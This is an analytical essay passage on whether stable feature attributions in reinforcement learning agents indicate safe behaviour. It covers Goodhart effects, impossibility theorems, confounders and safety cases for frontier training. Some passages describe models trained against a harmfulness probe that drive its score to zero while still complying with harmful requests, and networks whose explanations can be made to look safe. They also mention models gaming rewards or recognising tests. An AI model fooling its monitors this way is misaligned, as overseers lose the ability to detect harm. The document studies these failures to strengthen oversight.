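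The method also lets researchers vary stability directly, which is rarely possible. They could update the weights at every step in some runs, freeze them halfway through others, and add random fluctuations around the same average in a third group. If fluctuating weights caused more collapses, instability in the attributions would be harmful in this algorithm. The result would not carry over to an ordinary agent, because its actor doesn't use the attributions. Neither this method nor the image-based one below shows that attributions that happen to be stable protect an agent.

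### Training an agent on its own salient pixels

Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier used attributions to make agents less sensitive to distracting backgrounds. Their method, SGQN, adds two losses to SAC. Both use a mask M that keeps only the pixels with the highest attributions for the Q-value, the top 5% or 2% depending on the task:

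$$L_C = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q(s,a) - Q(s \odot M, a)\right)^2\right], \qquad L_{SL} = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{BCE}\left(\hat{M}(\tau(s),a),\, M\right)\right]$$

The consistency loss L_C compares the Q-value of the full image s with that of the masked image s ⊙ M. It is zero if erasing the pixels outside the mask does not change the Q-value. A constant Q-function would also make it zero, but the ordinary Q-learning loss rules that out. L_SL trains the network to find the important pixels despite a distracting background. The network receives τ(s), which is s blended with a random photograph, and predicts the mask of the original image. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) penalises wrong predictions.

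Bertoin and colleagues trained agents on five control tasks with a plain background and repeated each experiment five times. They then replaced the background, and in a harder test also the ground and shadows. The table gives average returns over the five tasks:

| Agent | Training scene | New background | New background and ground | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 | 5 hours |
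| SAC with consistency loss | 781 | 647 | 362 | 5 hours |
| SAC with mask prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 | 15 hours |
| SAC with both (SGQN) | 938 | 906 | 747 | 15 hours |

On the hardest test, the two losses together raised the return by 621 points, well above the sum of their separate gains (236 and 249). The consistency loss nearly tripled SAC's return without lengthening training, so extra computation can't explain that gain. SVEA, the best competing method, also trained for 15 hours and reached 468.

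The controls for regularization are less complete. SVEA and SODA, two methods that train on altered images, use losses similar to SGQN's but without attributions. Combining them gave only 401, so adding two regularizing losses isn't enough. The experiments don't include a mask that keeps the same number of pixels at random. This would be a natural control, because Bertoin and colleagues argue that SGQN's masks are close to random at the start of training and still leave enough information to learn from.

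*Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) reports a similar control in supervised learning, for two methods that train models to answer questions about images by attending to the regions people consider relevant. Training on the irrelevant regions instead gave results within 0.3% of the originals. SGQN's gains are much larger and may have a different cause, but this result is a good reason to run the random-mask test.

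SGQN also failed badly in one case, when one set of new colours and textures reduced its score to −72 on a task where a robot arm puts a peg in a box. SAC, SODA and SVEA all scored higher. Later tests were mostly favourable. In *RL-ViGen* (2023), a benchmark for visual generalization, SGQN kept working after large changes of camera view that made nearly every other method fail. Newer methods, including those in *Focus On What Matters* (2024) and *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), have reportedly outperformed SGQN on the hardest backgrounds.

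### Returns without violation counts

Neither Li and colleagues nor Bertoin and colleagues counted constraint violations. *Learning Generalizable Agents via Saliency-Guided Features Decorrelation* (2023), which compares another saliency-guided method with SGQN, also uses total reward as its main measure. BipedalWalker comes closest to a safety test because the robot loses 100 points when it falls, but Li and colleagues report only the total return, not how often it fell.

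Guiding training with attributions could even make violations more likely. If the cart's reward doesn't depend on its speed, speed may get a small Shapley value and therefore a small weight. The actor would then have trouble learning to brake when the cart is going too fast. SGQN could similarly learn to ignore a warning light that has no effect on reward. A safer design would also compute attributions for an estimate of future costs, and keep any feature that matters for either estimate.

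### When the monitored score becomes the target

Li and colleagues use attributions as an input to learning, without a loss that favours particular attributions. SGQN does train the network to produce attributions of a certain kind, so its sharp saliency maps are weak evidence that the agent has learned to use the right parts of the image. Bertoin and colleagues recognised this and cited Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, so they also inspected maps from two other methods. One of these, guided Grad-CAM, incorporates guided backpropagation, the gradient method used in training, so only the other, which covers parts of the image, is an independent check. The agent's returns on new backgrounds are better evidence because they measure its behaviour.

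The same problem would arise if an engineer added a penalty for attribution drift to the training loss. Suppose that without the penalty, 20 of 100 runs fail, and drift is low in 72 of the 80 healthy runs and 8 of the 20 failing ones. A run with low drift then has a 90% chance of being healthy. If the penalty makes drift low in all 100 runs without preventing any failures, that chance falls to 80%, the same as for a run picked at random, so low drift no longer helps identify healthy runs.

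*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) makes the general argument. A score may be valid for the systems on which researchers tested it, but systems built to do well on that score are a different population. To see how quickly a drift penalty loses its value, an engineer could borrow a measure from *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023):

$$\text{NDH} = f(1) - f(\lambda^*)$$

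Here f(λ) is the true reward after optimising a proxy reward with pressure λ, and λ* is the pressure at which the true reward peaks. If the true reward rises to 0.8 and then drops to 0.5 at full pressure, the result is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. For a drift penalty, λ would be its strength, and f could be the share of steps without a violation.

The most recent direct evidence comes from probes on language model activations. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to lower a probe's harmfulness score. With a frozen probe, the training loss could reach zero while the model still complied with harmful requests. Continually updating the probes made the models less harmful and more honest, and newly fitted probes could still detect both properties. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) also found that retrained probes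 recovered their accuracy, but the original probe remained usable only under some training methods. So training on an internal score doesn't always make that score unusable, although the 2026 study doesn't establish what happens under stronger optimisation.

Developers are already using such scores as rewards. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes to reward factually correct claims. *Saliency-R1* (2026) rewards a vision-language model when its saliency map covers the image regions that people marked as relevant.

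A monitor may be harder to update if it uses attributions rather than probes. Researchers can refit a probe on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Gradient-times-input is a fixed formula that can't be refit, and there are no labels for what an agent's attributions should be. If a network learned to produce gradients that made it look safe, an engineer would have to switch to another attribution method, or change the inputs and watch what the agent does.

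## From correlation to a causal safety claim

An engineer who records attributions but never trains the network on them avoids turning the measure into a target. However, stable attributions on the probe set over many checkpoints can still mislead the engineer into concluding that the policy will keep to its constraint.

This inference has a mechanistic defence and a statistical one. The mechanistic defence is that attributions show what the policy depends on and behaviour stays the same as long as the attributions do, so an agent that has kept within its limit so far will continue to do so. The statistical defence, which assumes no mechanism, is that low drift went together with few violations in earlier runs and should do so again in the next one.

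### Whether attributions reflect what the agent learned

The mechanistic defence fails if an attribution method hardly responds to the network's weights. When Adebayo and colleagues ran the layer-randomization check on image classifiers in 2018, some saliency maps barely changed. Huber, Limmer and André (2022) ran the same test on reinforcement learning agents in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They trained a DQN agent on each of four Atari games, randomized its layers starting with the output layer, and used 1,000 states per game to compare how much the maps from five perturbation methods changed.

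Most of the methods passed. The clear exception was Noise Sensitivity, the blurring method Greydanus and colleagues used to make their maps of Breakout and Pong. Randomizing the output layer changed its maps little, even though that layer turns the network's internal features into a value for each action. Huber and colleagues traced the problem to the formula, which adds up the changes in all the action values. When they kept the blurring but measured only the chosen action's value, the maps depended much more on the output layer. An engineer who tracked drift with the original formula could therefore see stable maps while training was changing the agent's preferences in the output layer.

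A method can pass the test by responding strongly to the weights and still give the highest scores to the wrong pixels. Huber and colleagues added a test of accuracy. They started from a fully scrambled screen, restored the pixels in order of their attribution, and measured how quickly the agent's output recovered. No method did well on every version of this test. In one version, they scrambled the screen with random noise and measured how much better the chosen action was than the average action. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, maps of random numbers scored slightly higher on this version than all the methods in the main comparison. Two variants that altered the screen differently later beat the random maps.

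The best method also depended on what the engineer wanted to explain. SARFA, which isolates the effect on one action, worked best for the agent's choice, while covering parts of the screen worked best for its estimate of the state's value. In Pac-Man, the other methods often highlighted the score display, but none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at did. Like the cart's battery charge, the score can matter for a value map without affecting the agent's choice, because it shows how well the game is going but not which way to turn.

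### What complete and linear methods cannot reveal

SHAP has a deeper limitation, which Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved for every attribution method with two properties:

- A method is complete if its scores add up, as Shapley values do, to the output minus its average over a baseline set of inputs.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

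SHAP has both properties. So does integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one.

Suppose an engineer wants to know how the output would respond if one feature moved a little from its present value, for instance whether more speed would raise or lower the value of driving on. The engineer sees only the attribution at that input and applies some rule to decide between two answers. The rule's sensitivity is how often it detects the second answer when that is true, and its specificity is how often it keeps to the first answer when that is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

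$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin instead of using the attribution gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better result.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes some values of the feature outside the small range the engineer is asking about, which is nearly always true. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a simple piecewise linear function outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can do this. Linear models can't, so the theorem doesn't apply to the warehouse cart's original Q-function.

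A cart with a curved Q-function illustrates the proof. Suppose the value of driving on depends only on speed, and the baseline contains speeds of 1 and 5 equally often. Q-functions A and B both give a value of 1 at speed 1 and 3 at speed 5. The baseline average is 2, so a complete method must attribute 3 − 2 = 1 to speed at speed 5 under either function. But between speeds 4 and 6, A falls by 1 for each extra unit of speed, while B rises by 1. If training turned A into B, SHAP drift at speed 5 would be zero, even though the agent would have switched from valuing a slower cart to valuing a faster one.

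Bilodeau and colleagues have some evidence that the problem is not limited to worst-case pairs of functions that training may never produce. They proved that for simple functions of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the slope in 25% to 50% of cases under mild conditions. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether they could use attributions to tell which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. All of these networks were trained with supervised learning, so the results for reinforcement learning agents could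 differ.

A stronger reply is that a monitor checks more than one input. At a probe state with speed 4, the change from A to B would lower the attribution from 2 to 0, making the drift obvious. However, the Q-value there would also fall from 4 to 2, so an engineer who compared outputs at several speeds would see the same change without computing any attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated evaluation, though it can require many evaluations when many features matter together. They estimate that, for ten features and a function that changes no faster than its inputs, about 20,000 evaluations would detect a real dependence more than 90% of the time without false positives. An engineer who cares mainly about the speed feature needs far fewer.

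The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients because they aren't complete, and they describe how the output responds to a very small change in the input. But how well a model performs doesn't determine its gradient scores. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) note in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* that researchers have altered networks so that explanations match a chosen target while accuracy stays the same.

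### The same gradient with later braking

Even if a gradient is correct at every checkpoint, its stability doesn't guarantee stable behaviour. Suppose an agent with a speed limit of 0.5 computes a braking score

$$b(v) = w\,(v - c)$$

and brakes whenever the score is positive, that is, whenever its velocity v exceeds c. At first c is 0.4, so the agent starts braking with 0.1 to spare. Further training moves c to 0.6. Now every braking action comes after the agent has already broken the limit.

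At both checkpoints, the gradient of the score is w, gradient-times-input is wv, and the Shapley value, with the baseline frozen, is w times the difference between v and its average. None of these contains c, so all three methods give zero drift on every probe state.

Explaining the probability of braking would help only with some attribution methods. If the agent brakes with probability σ(20(v − c)), where σ is the sigmoid function, moving c multiplies the gradient by the same factor for every feature. Dhayalkar's formula removes that factor when it scales the scores to sum to 1. The Shapley value of the probability would reveal the change in c, because at a velocity of 0.5 the probability drops from 0.88 to 0.12. But computing that Shapley value requires computing the probability, which already shows the problem.

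The difficulty is general. Two functions that have the same gradient everywhere in a connected region can still differ by a constant, and a constant is enough to move a threshold. It is possible to repair the premise by also recording the output at one reference state x₀. If the gradient has changed by at most η at every point on the line from x₀ to x, then

$$|\Delta f(x)| \le |\Delta f(x_0)| + \eta\,\lVert x - x_0 \rVert$$

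where Δf is the change in output between the two checkpoints. Take the braking score with w = 1 and c = 0.4, and suppose that its value at a standstill hasn't changed and that η is 0.05. The threshold can then have moved up to 0.4/0.95 ≈ 0.42 at most, which is safely below the limit.

A drift curve doesn't provide this guarantee, because the bound requires raw gradients instead of scaled ones and the largest change along the whole line instead of an average over a probe set. None of the studies that tracked attributions over training reports such a bound.

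Training rarely changes a single constant. An update to a deep network alters many weights at once, so attributions would plausibly drift in most cases when the braking threshold moves. This may be the best reason to think that drift is informative in practice. However, a change of 0.2 in the threshold is enough to make braking unsafe, and the accompanying drift might be no larger than in an ordinary healthy run. An experiment could settle this by recording, at each checkpoint, both the drift and the speed at which the agent starts braking.

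Stable behaviour would also have to be safe in the states the agent meets next. For example, a cart that brakes at the same speed as before needs a longer distance to stop if it carries a heavier load. If a filter such as the CartPole wrapper has been enforcing the limit, a record with no violations is little evidence of what the policy would do without the filter.

### Large drift without a change in behaviour

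The premise also fails in the other direction, because attributions can change while behavior stays the same. Suppose the cart has two identical speed sensors, both reading v, and its braking score weights the first by 1 and the second by 0. If the weights swap, gradient-times-input goes from (v, 0) to (0, v). Over these two features alone, cosine drift is 1 and Spearman drift is 2, the highest values either formula can give for absolute scores. Yet the cart brakes at the same moments as before, as long as the sensors agree.

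A complete swap is unlikely in this linear example, because ordinary gradient descent always gives two identical inputs identical updates. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, causes a milder version of the effect. It gradually evens out the two weights, because 0.5 and 0.5 give the same score as 1 and 0 with a smaller sum of squares. The cosine drift between those two checkpoints would be 0.29, which would be a false alarm.

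Duplicated inputs are common in reinforcement learning. The Atari agents of Huber and colleagues receive the last four frames at once, so wherever nothing moves, the network receives the same pixel four times. Adding up the scores of duplicates before computing drift solves the problem for exact copies. Sengupta and colleagues similarly require that an attribution method's explanation for a redundant pair of features agree with its explanation after the two are merged. Their example is a temperature given in both Celsius and Fahrenheit.

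Features that are only strongly correlated are harder to handle. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. Complete here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that scores add up. If one good model relies on the first sensor and an equally good one relies on the second, a faithful ranking must put a different sensor first for each model, while a stable ranking must put the same sensor first for both. A method can avoid this conflict by declaring a tie, but then it no longer identifies which sensor the model uses.

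That information can matter for safety. After the swap, a fault in the first sensor would be harmless, but a fault in the second would leave the cart unable to brake. A shift in attribution from one sensor to the other is a poor sign of changed behaviour in normal operation, but it shows which sensor fault the cart has become vulnerable to.

### A correlation of 0.9 from a shared trend

One can accept all of this and still defend the diagnostic on statistical grounds, because such cases may be rare. If drift and violations have been correlated in the past, an engineer can use drift to judge how likely violations are. How reliable that judgement is depends on what produces the correlation.

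Let D be the drift and V the number of violations at checkpoint t, in suitable units, and suppose that both follow the same trend T plus their own noise:

$$D_t = T_t + e_t, \qquad V_t = T_t + u_t, \qquad \text{corr}(D, V) = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Here σ_T² is the variance of the trend over the run, and σ² is the variance of each of the two independent noise terms. If the trend has nine times the variance of each noise term, the correlation is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9.

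The correlation in this example is high only because drift and violations are both high early in training and low later. Subtracting the trend from each series leaves only e and u, whose correlation is zero. A jump in drift at one checkpoint does not help predict violations at that checkpoint or the next, so the high correlation is not strong support for monitoring.

In practice the engineer has to estimate the trend, and a poor estimate leaves some of the false correlation in place. Suppose the trend decays exponentially to 5% of its starting height over the run, and the engineer subtracts the best straight line from each series. A straight line can't fit the curve, so both series keep the same leftover curve and the correlation falls only to about 0.53. Correlating the changes from one checkpoint to the next works better here. With 100 checkpoints, the changes in the trend are tiny compared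 with the changes in the noise, so the correlation drops below 0.01.

Removing the trend can also remove a real relationship. If an agent breaks the limit less often because it gradually stops relying on an irrelevant feature, the true connection lies in the slow trend, and a correlation of zero after detrending would be misleading. Comparing different runs at the same training step is better because it removes any trend that all the runs share while keeping the differences between them. If the runs with the highest drift at step 50,000 have more violations at step 60,000, the passage of training time can't explain the difference.

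### Common causes

Differences between runs can still have a common cause, and the most obvious candidate is the learning rate. Many training schedules lower it during the run, and the resulting smaller updates both reduce drift and make the return steadier. If an engineer set the learning rate to zero before training began, the untrained network's attributions would be perfectly stable at every checkpoint, but the agent would be no safer than it was at the start.

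Falling exploration is another possible common cause. It may explain part of the drop in violations on CartPole, and it makes the agent's data more uniform, which may reduce drift.

For weight decay there is experimental evidence, though from supervised learning. Meyer and colleagues trained small networks on tables of data, including health statistics with which the network predicted whether a country's life expectancy was above the global median. They then trained the networks further on a changed version of the data and measured how far the weights and the gradients moved:

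| Weight decay | Change in weights | Change in gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.69 | 0.201 |
| 0.001 | 1.53 | 0.122 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.010 |

The strongest weight decay reduced the change in gradients by a factor of twenty, although the models they compared had similar accuracy. Their theory predicts this direction. Under some simplifying assumptions, the distance that the weights move is at most

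$$\lVert \theta_2 - \theta_1 \rVert \le \sqrt{\frac{L\,d}{\gamma}} + C$$

where d is the size of the change in the data, γ is the strength of the weight decay, L measures how sharply the first model responds to its inputs, and C is a small constant. More weight decay keeps the weights closer together, and similar weights give similar gradients. Meyer and colleagues also found effects of the learning rate, its decay, the batch size and the number of epochs.

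Part of the twentyfold reduction may come from scale, since smaller weights tend to produce smaller gradients and the table compares raw gradients. Either way, an engineer comparing two runs with different weight decay could see a large difference in attribution stability unrelated to how well either model works.

Engineers choose these settings, so they can run experiments to distinguish between the explanations. They could keep the learning rate constant in half of the runs and lower it in the other half, and do the same for exploration within each half. If drift predicts violations only where the learning rate falls, the schedule explains the correlation. It would be particularly useful to also try lowering the learning rate early, while the agent still breaks its limit often. Drift should fall at once, and engineers could check whether violations fall with it.

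### When a predictor need not be a cause

Even if drift doesn't cause violations and the two only share a cause, monitoring drift can help engineers predict violations, just as a falling barometer helps sailors predict storms. For this to work, the new run has to resemble the ones in which the engineer measured the relationship, and the failures have to be of the same kind. Nobody may act on drift directly, either by training the network to reduce it or by changing a setting that affects drift but not violations.

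The last condition is easy to break by accident. Suppose drift averages 0.30 in runs that go on to fail and 0.10 in healthy ones, and an engineer sets an alarm to go off above 0.20. The engineer then halves the learning rate to make training smoother, and drift halves in every run. Failing runs now average 0.15, too low to trigger the alarm. If the smaller learning rate hasn't prevented the failures, the engineer has stopped the alarm without making training any safer.

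The defence is also weaker for reassurance than for alarms. An alarm is useful if it catches some failures at little cost. Treating a quiet monitor as evidence of safety requires that it misses very few. Suppose that 5% of runs break their limit, and that drift stays low in 40% of those runs and in 90% of the others. Among runs with low drift, the share that break their limit is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.4}{0.05 \times 0.4 + 0.95 \times 0.9} \approx 2.3\%$$

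Low drift is associated with roughly half the risk. That might justify spending less time reading transcripts from low-drift runs, but it is far from showing that an agent will keep to its constraint.

### Surrogate endpoints

Medicine has long faced this problem. A trial that waits for patients to die or recover can take years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size. A correlation with the true outcome is not enough to justify using a surrogate to compare treatments.

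In the best-known failure, doctors prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats in heart attack survivors, because untreated survivors with frequent irregular beats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the late 1980s, compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but patients who took them died more than twice as often as those who took the placebo.

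In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate would need in order to replace the true outcome. The central condition is that once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome:

$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. The antiarrhythmic drugs fail this condition because, among patients with equally few irregular beats, those taking the drugs would still have had a higher risk.

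For attribution drift, the treatment is a change in the training method, such as a new learning-rate schedule. The surrogate is whether a run has low drift, and the true outcome is whether the agent breaks its limit. Suppose that an engineer trains 100 runs with the old method and 100 with a new one that raises the number of low-drift runs from 80 to 90:

| Method | Low-drift runs that break the limit | High-drift runs that break the limit | Total |
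|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 8 of 80 (10%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 20 |
| New, if Prentice's condition holds | 9 of 90 (10%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 15 |
| New, if it does not | 18 of 90 (20%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 24 |

In the last row, drift is still a useful predictor within the new method, because high-drift runs fail three times as often as low-drift ones. But the new method has more violations overall, despite its lower drift. This could happen if the new schedule lowers drift mainly by making updates smaller, so that some agents stop learning before they learn to brake.

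To check the condition with an 80% chance of telling a violation rate of 10% from one of 20%, engineers need about 200 low-drift runs for each method. They have an advantage over doctors because they can assign methods to runs at random and repeat the experiment as often as their resources allow. However, a surrogate that works for one change of method may fail for the next, just as one that works for one class of drugs may fail for another. Convincing evidence would show, across many different changes to training with each counted as one case, that the changes that reduced drift the most also reduced violations the most.

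### Evidence for each of the three claims

To support the settling claim, an engineer would have to show that drift falls when the return stabilizes, even in runs with constant learning rate and exploration, and that the connection remains after removing the trend.

Correlation across runs is enough to support the early-warning claim, provided it also holds on new runs. The withdrawn gradient-based predictor failed this kind of test. Some of the new runs should use a different learning-rate schedule, to check whether a threshold fixed in advance still works.

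The safety claim needs direct evidence about behaviour, and most of it doesn't involve attributions. The engineer could place the agent at speeds from 0.3 to 0.7 and record when it brakes, with any filter switched off. This would reveal the shift in the braking threshold. Changing only the speed reading would show whether the agent's braking depends on its speed. A long series of test episodes would then put an upper limit on the violation rate. If n independent episodes pass without a violation, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 clean episodes support a rate below 1%.

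Attributions could help choose these tests by identifying features worth testing, such as the sensor the cart has come to rely on. Showing that stability itself protects an agent would take an experiment that varies stability directly, like the one suggested for the SHAP-weighted kernel agent. In ordinary agents, it is hard to vary stability alone, because making the attributions more stable also changes the policy or how it learns.

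Tests of the present checkpoint also can't establish how later checkpoints will behave. The 300 clean episodes apply to one policy in one set of conditions, and the next thousand updates produce a different policy. Stable attributions can extend that result to later checkpoints only with something like the bound on gradients and outputs, although they are attractive because they seem to do so on their own.

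### Safety cases for training

Developers of the largest models now face this gap. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, extends the idea from deployment to training. It proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Full safety cases are still a goal, and OpenAI acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour.

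Tests of the current model aren't enough to justify continuing a run, because further training will produce a different model. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, describes guidelines that combine alignment training with containment and monitoring. Under these guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding hacks during training, keep checking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and block a run that crosses a set threshold. They should also attack their own sandboxes using checkpoints from the run, and store agents' transcripts so that nobody can edit them. A live monitor should detect misaligned actions and be able to pause a run before it leads to harm.

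The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that the guidelines also call for several senior managers to review each safety case, and that any one of them should be able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It still relied more on sandboxes and monitoring during training than after deployment, because a model's alignment is less certain while it is being trained.

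Attribution drift would have only a limited role in such a case. The live monitor that The Indian Express describes tracks what agents do and should have high recall, so that it misses few real problems. A drift monitor has not been shown to have high recall, and it would miss both the late-braking agent and the cart that has ignored its speed since the middle of training. An engineer could still rerun the behavioural tests when drift rises. Those tests would also have to run on a fixed schedule, because a braking threshold can move from 0.4 to 0.6 while drift stays at zero.
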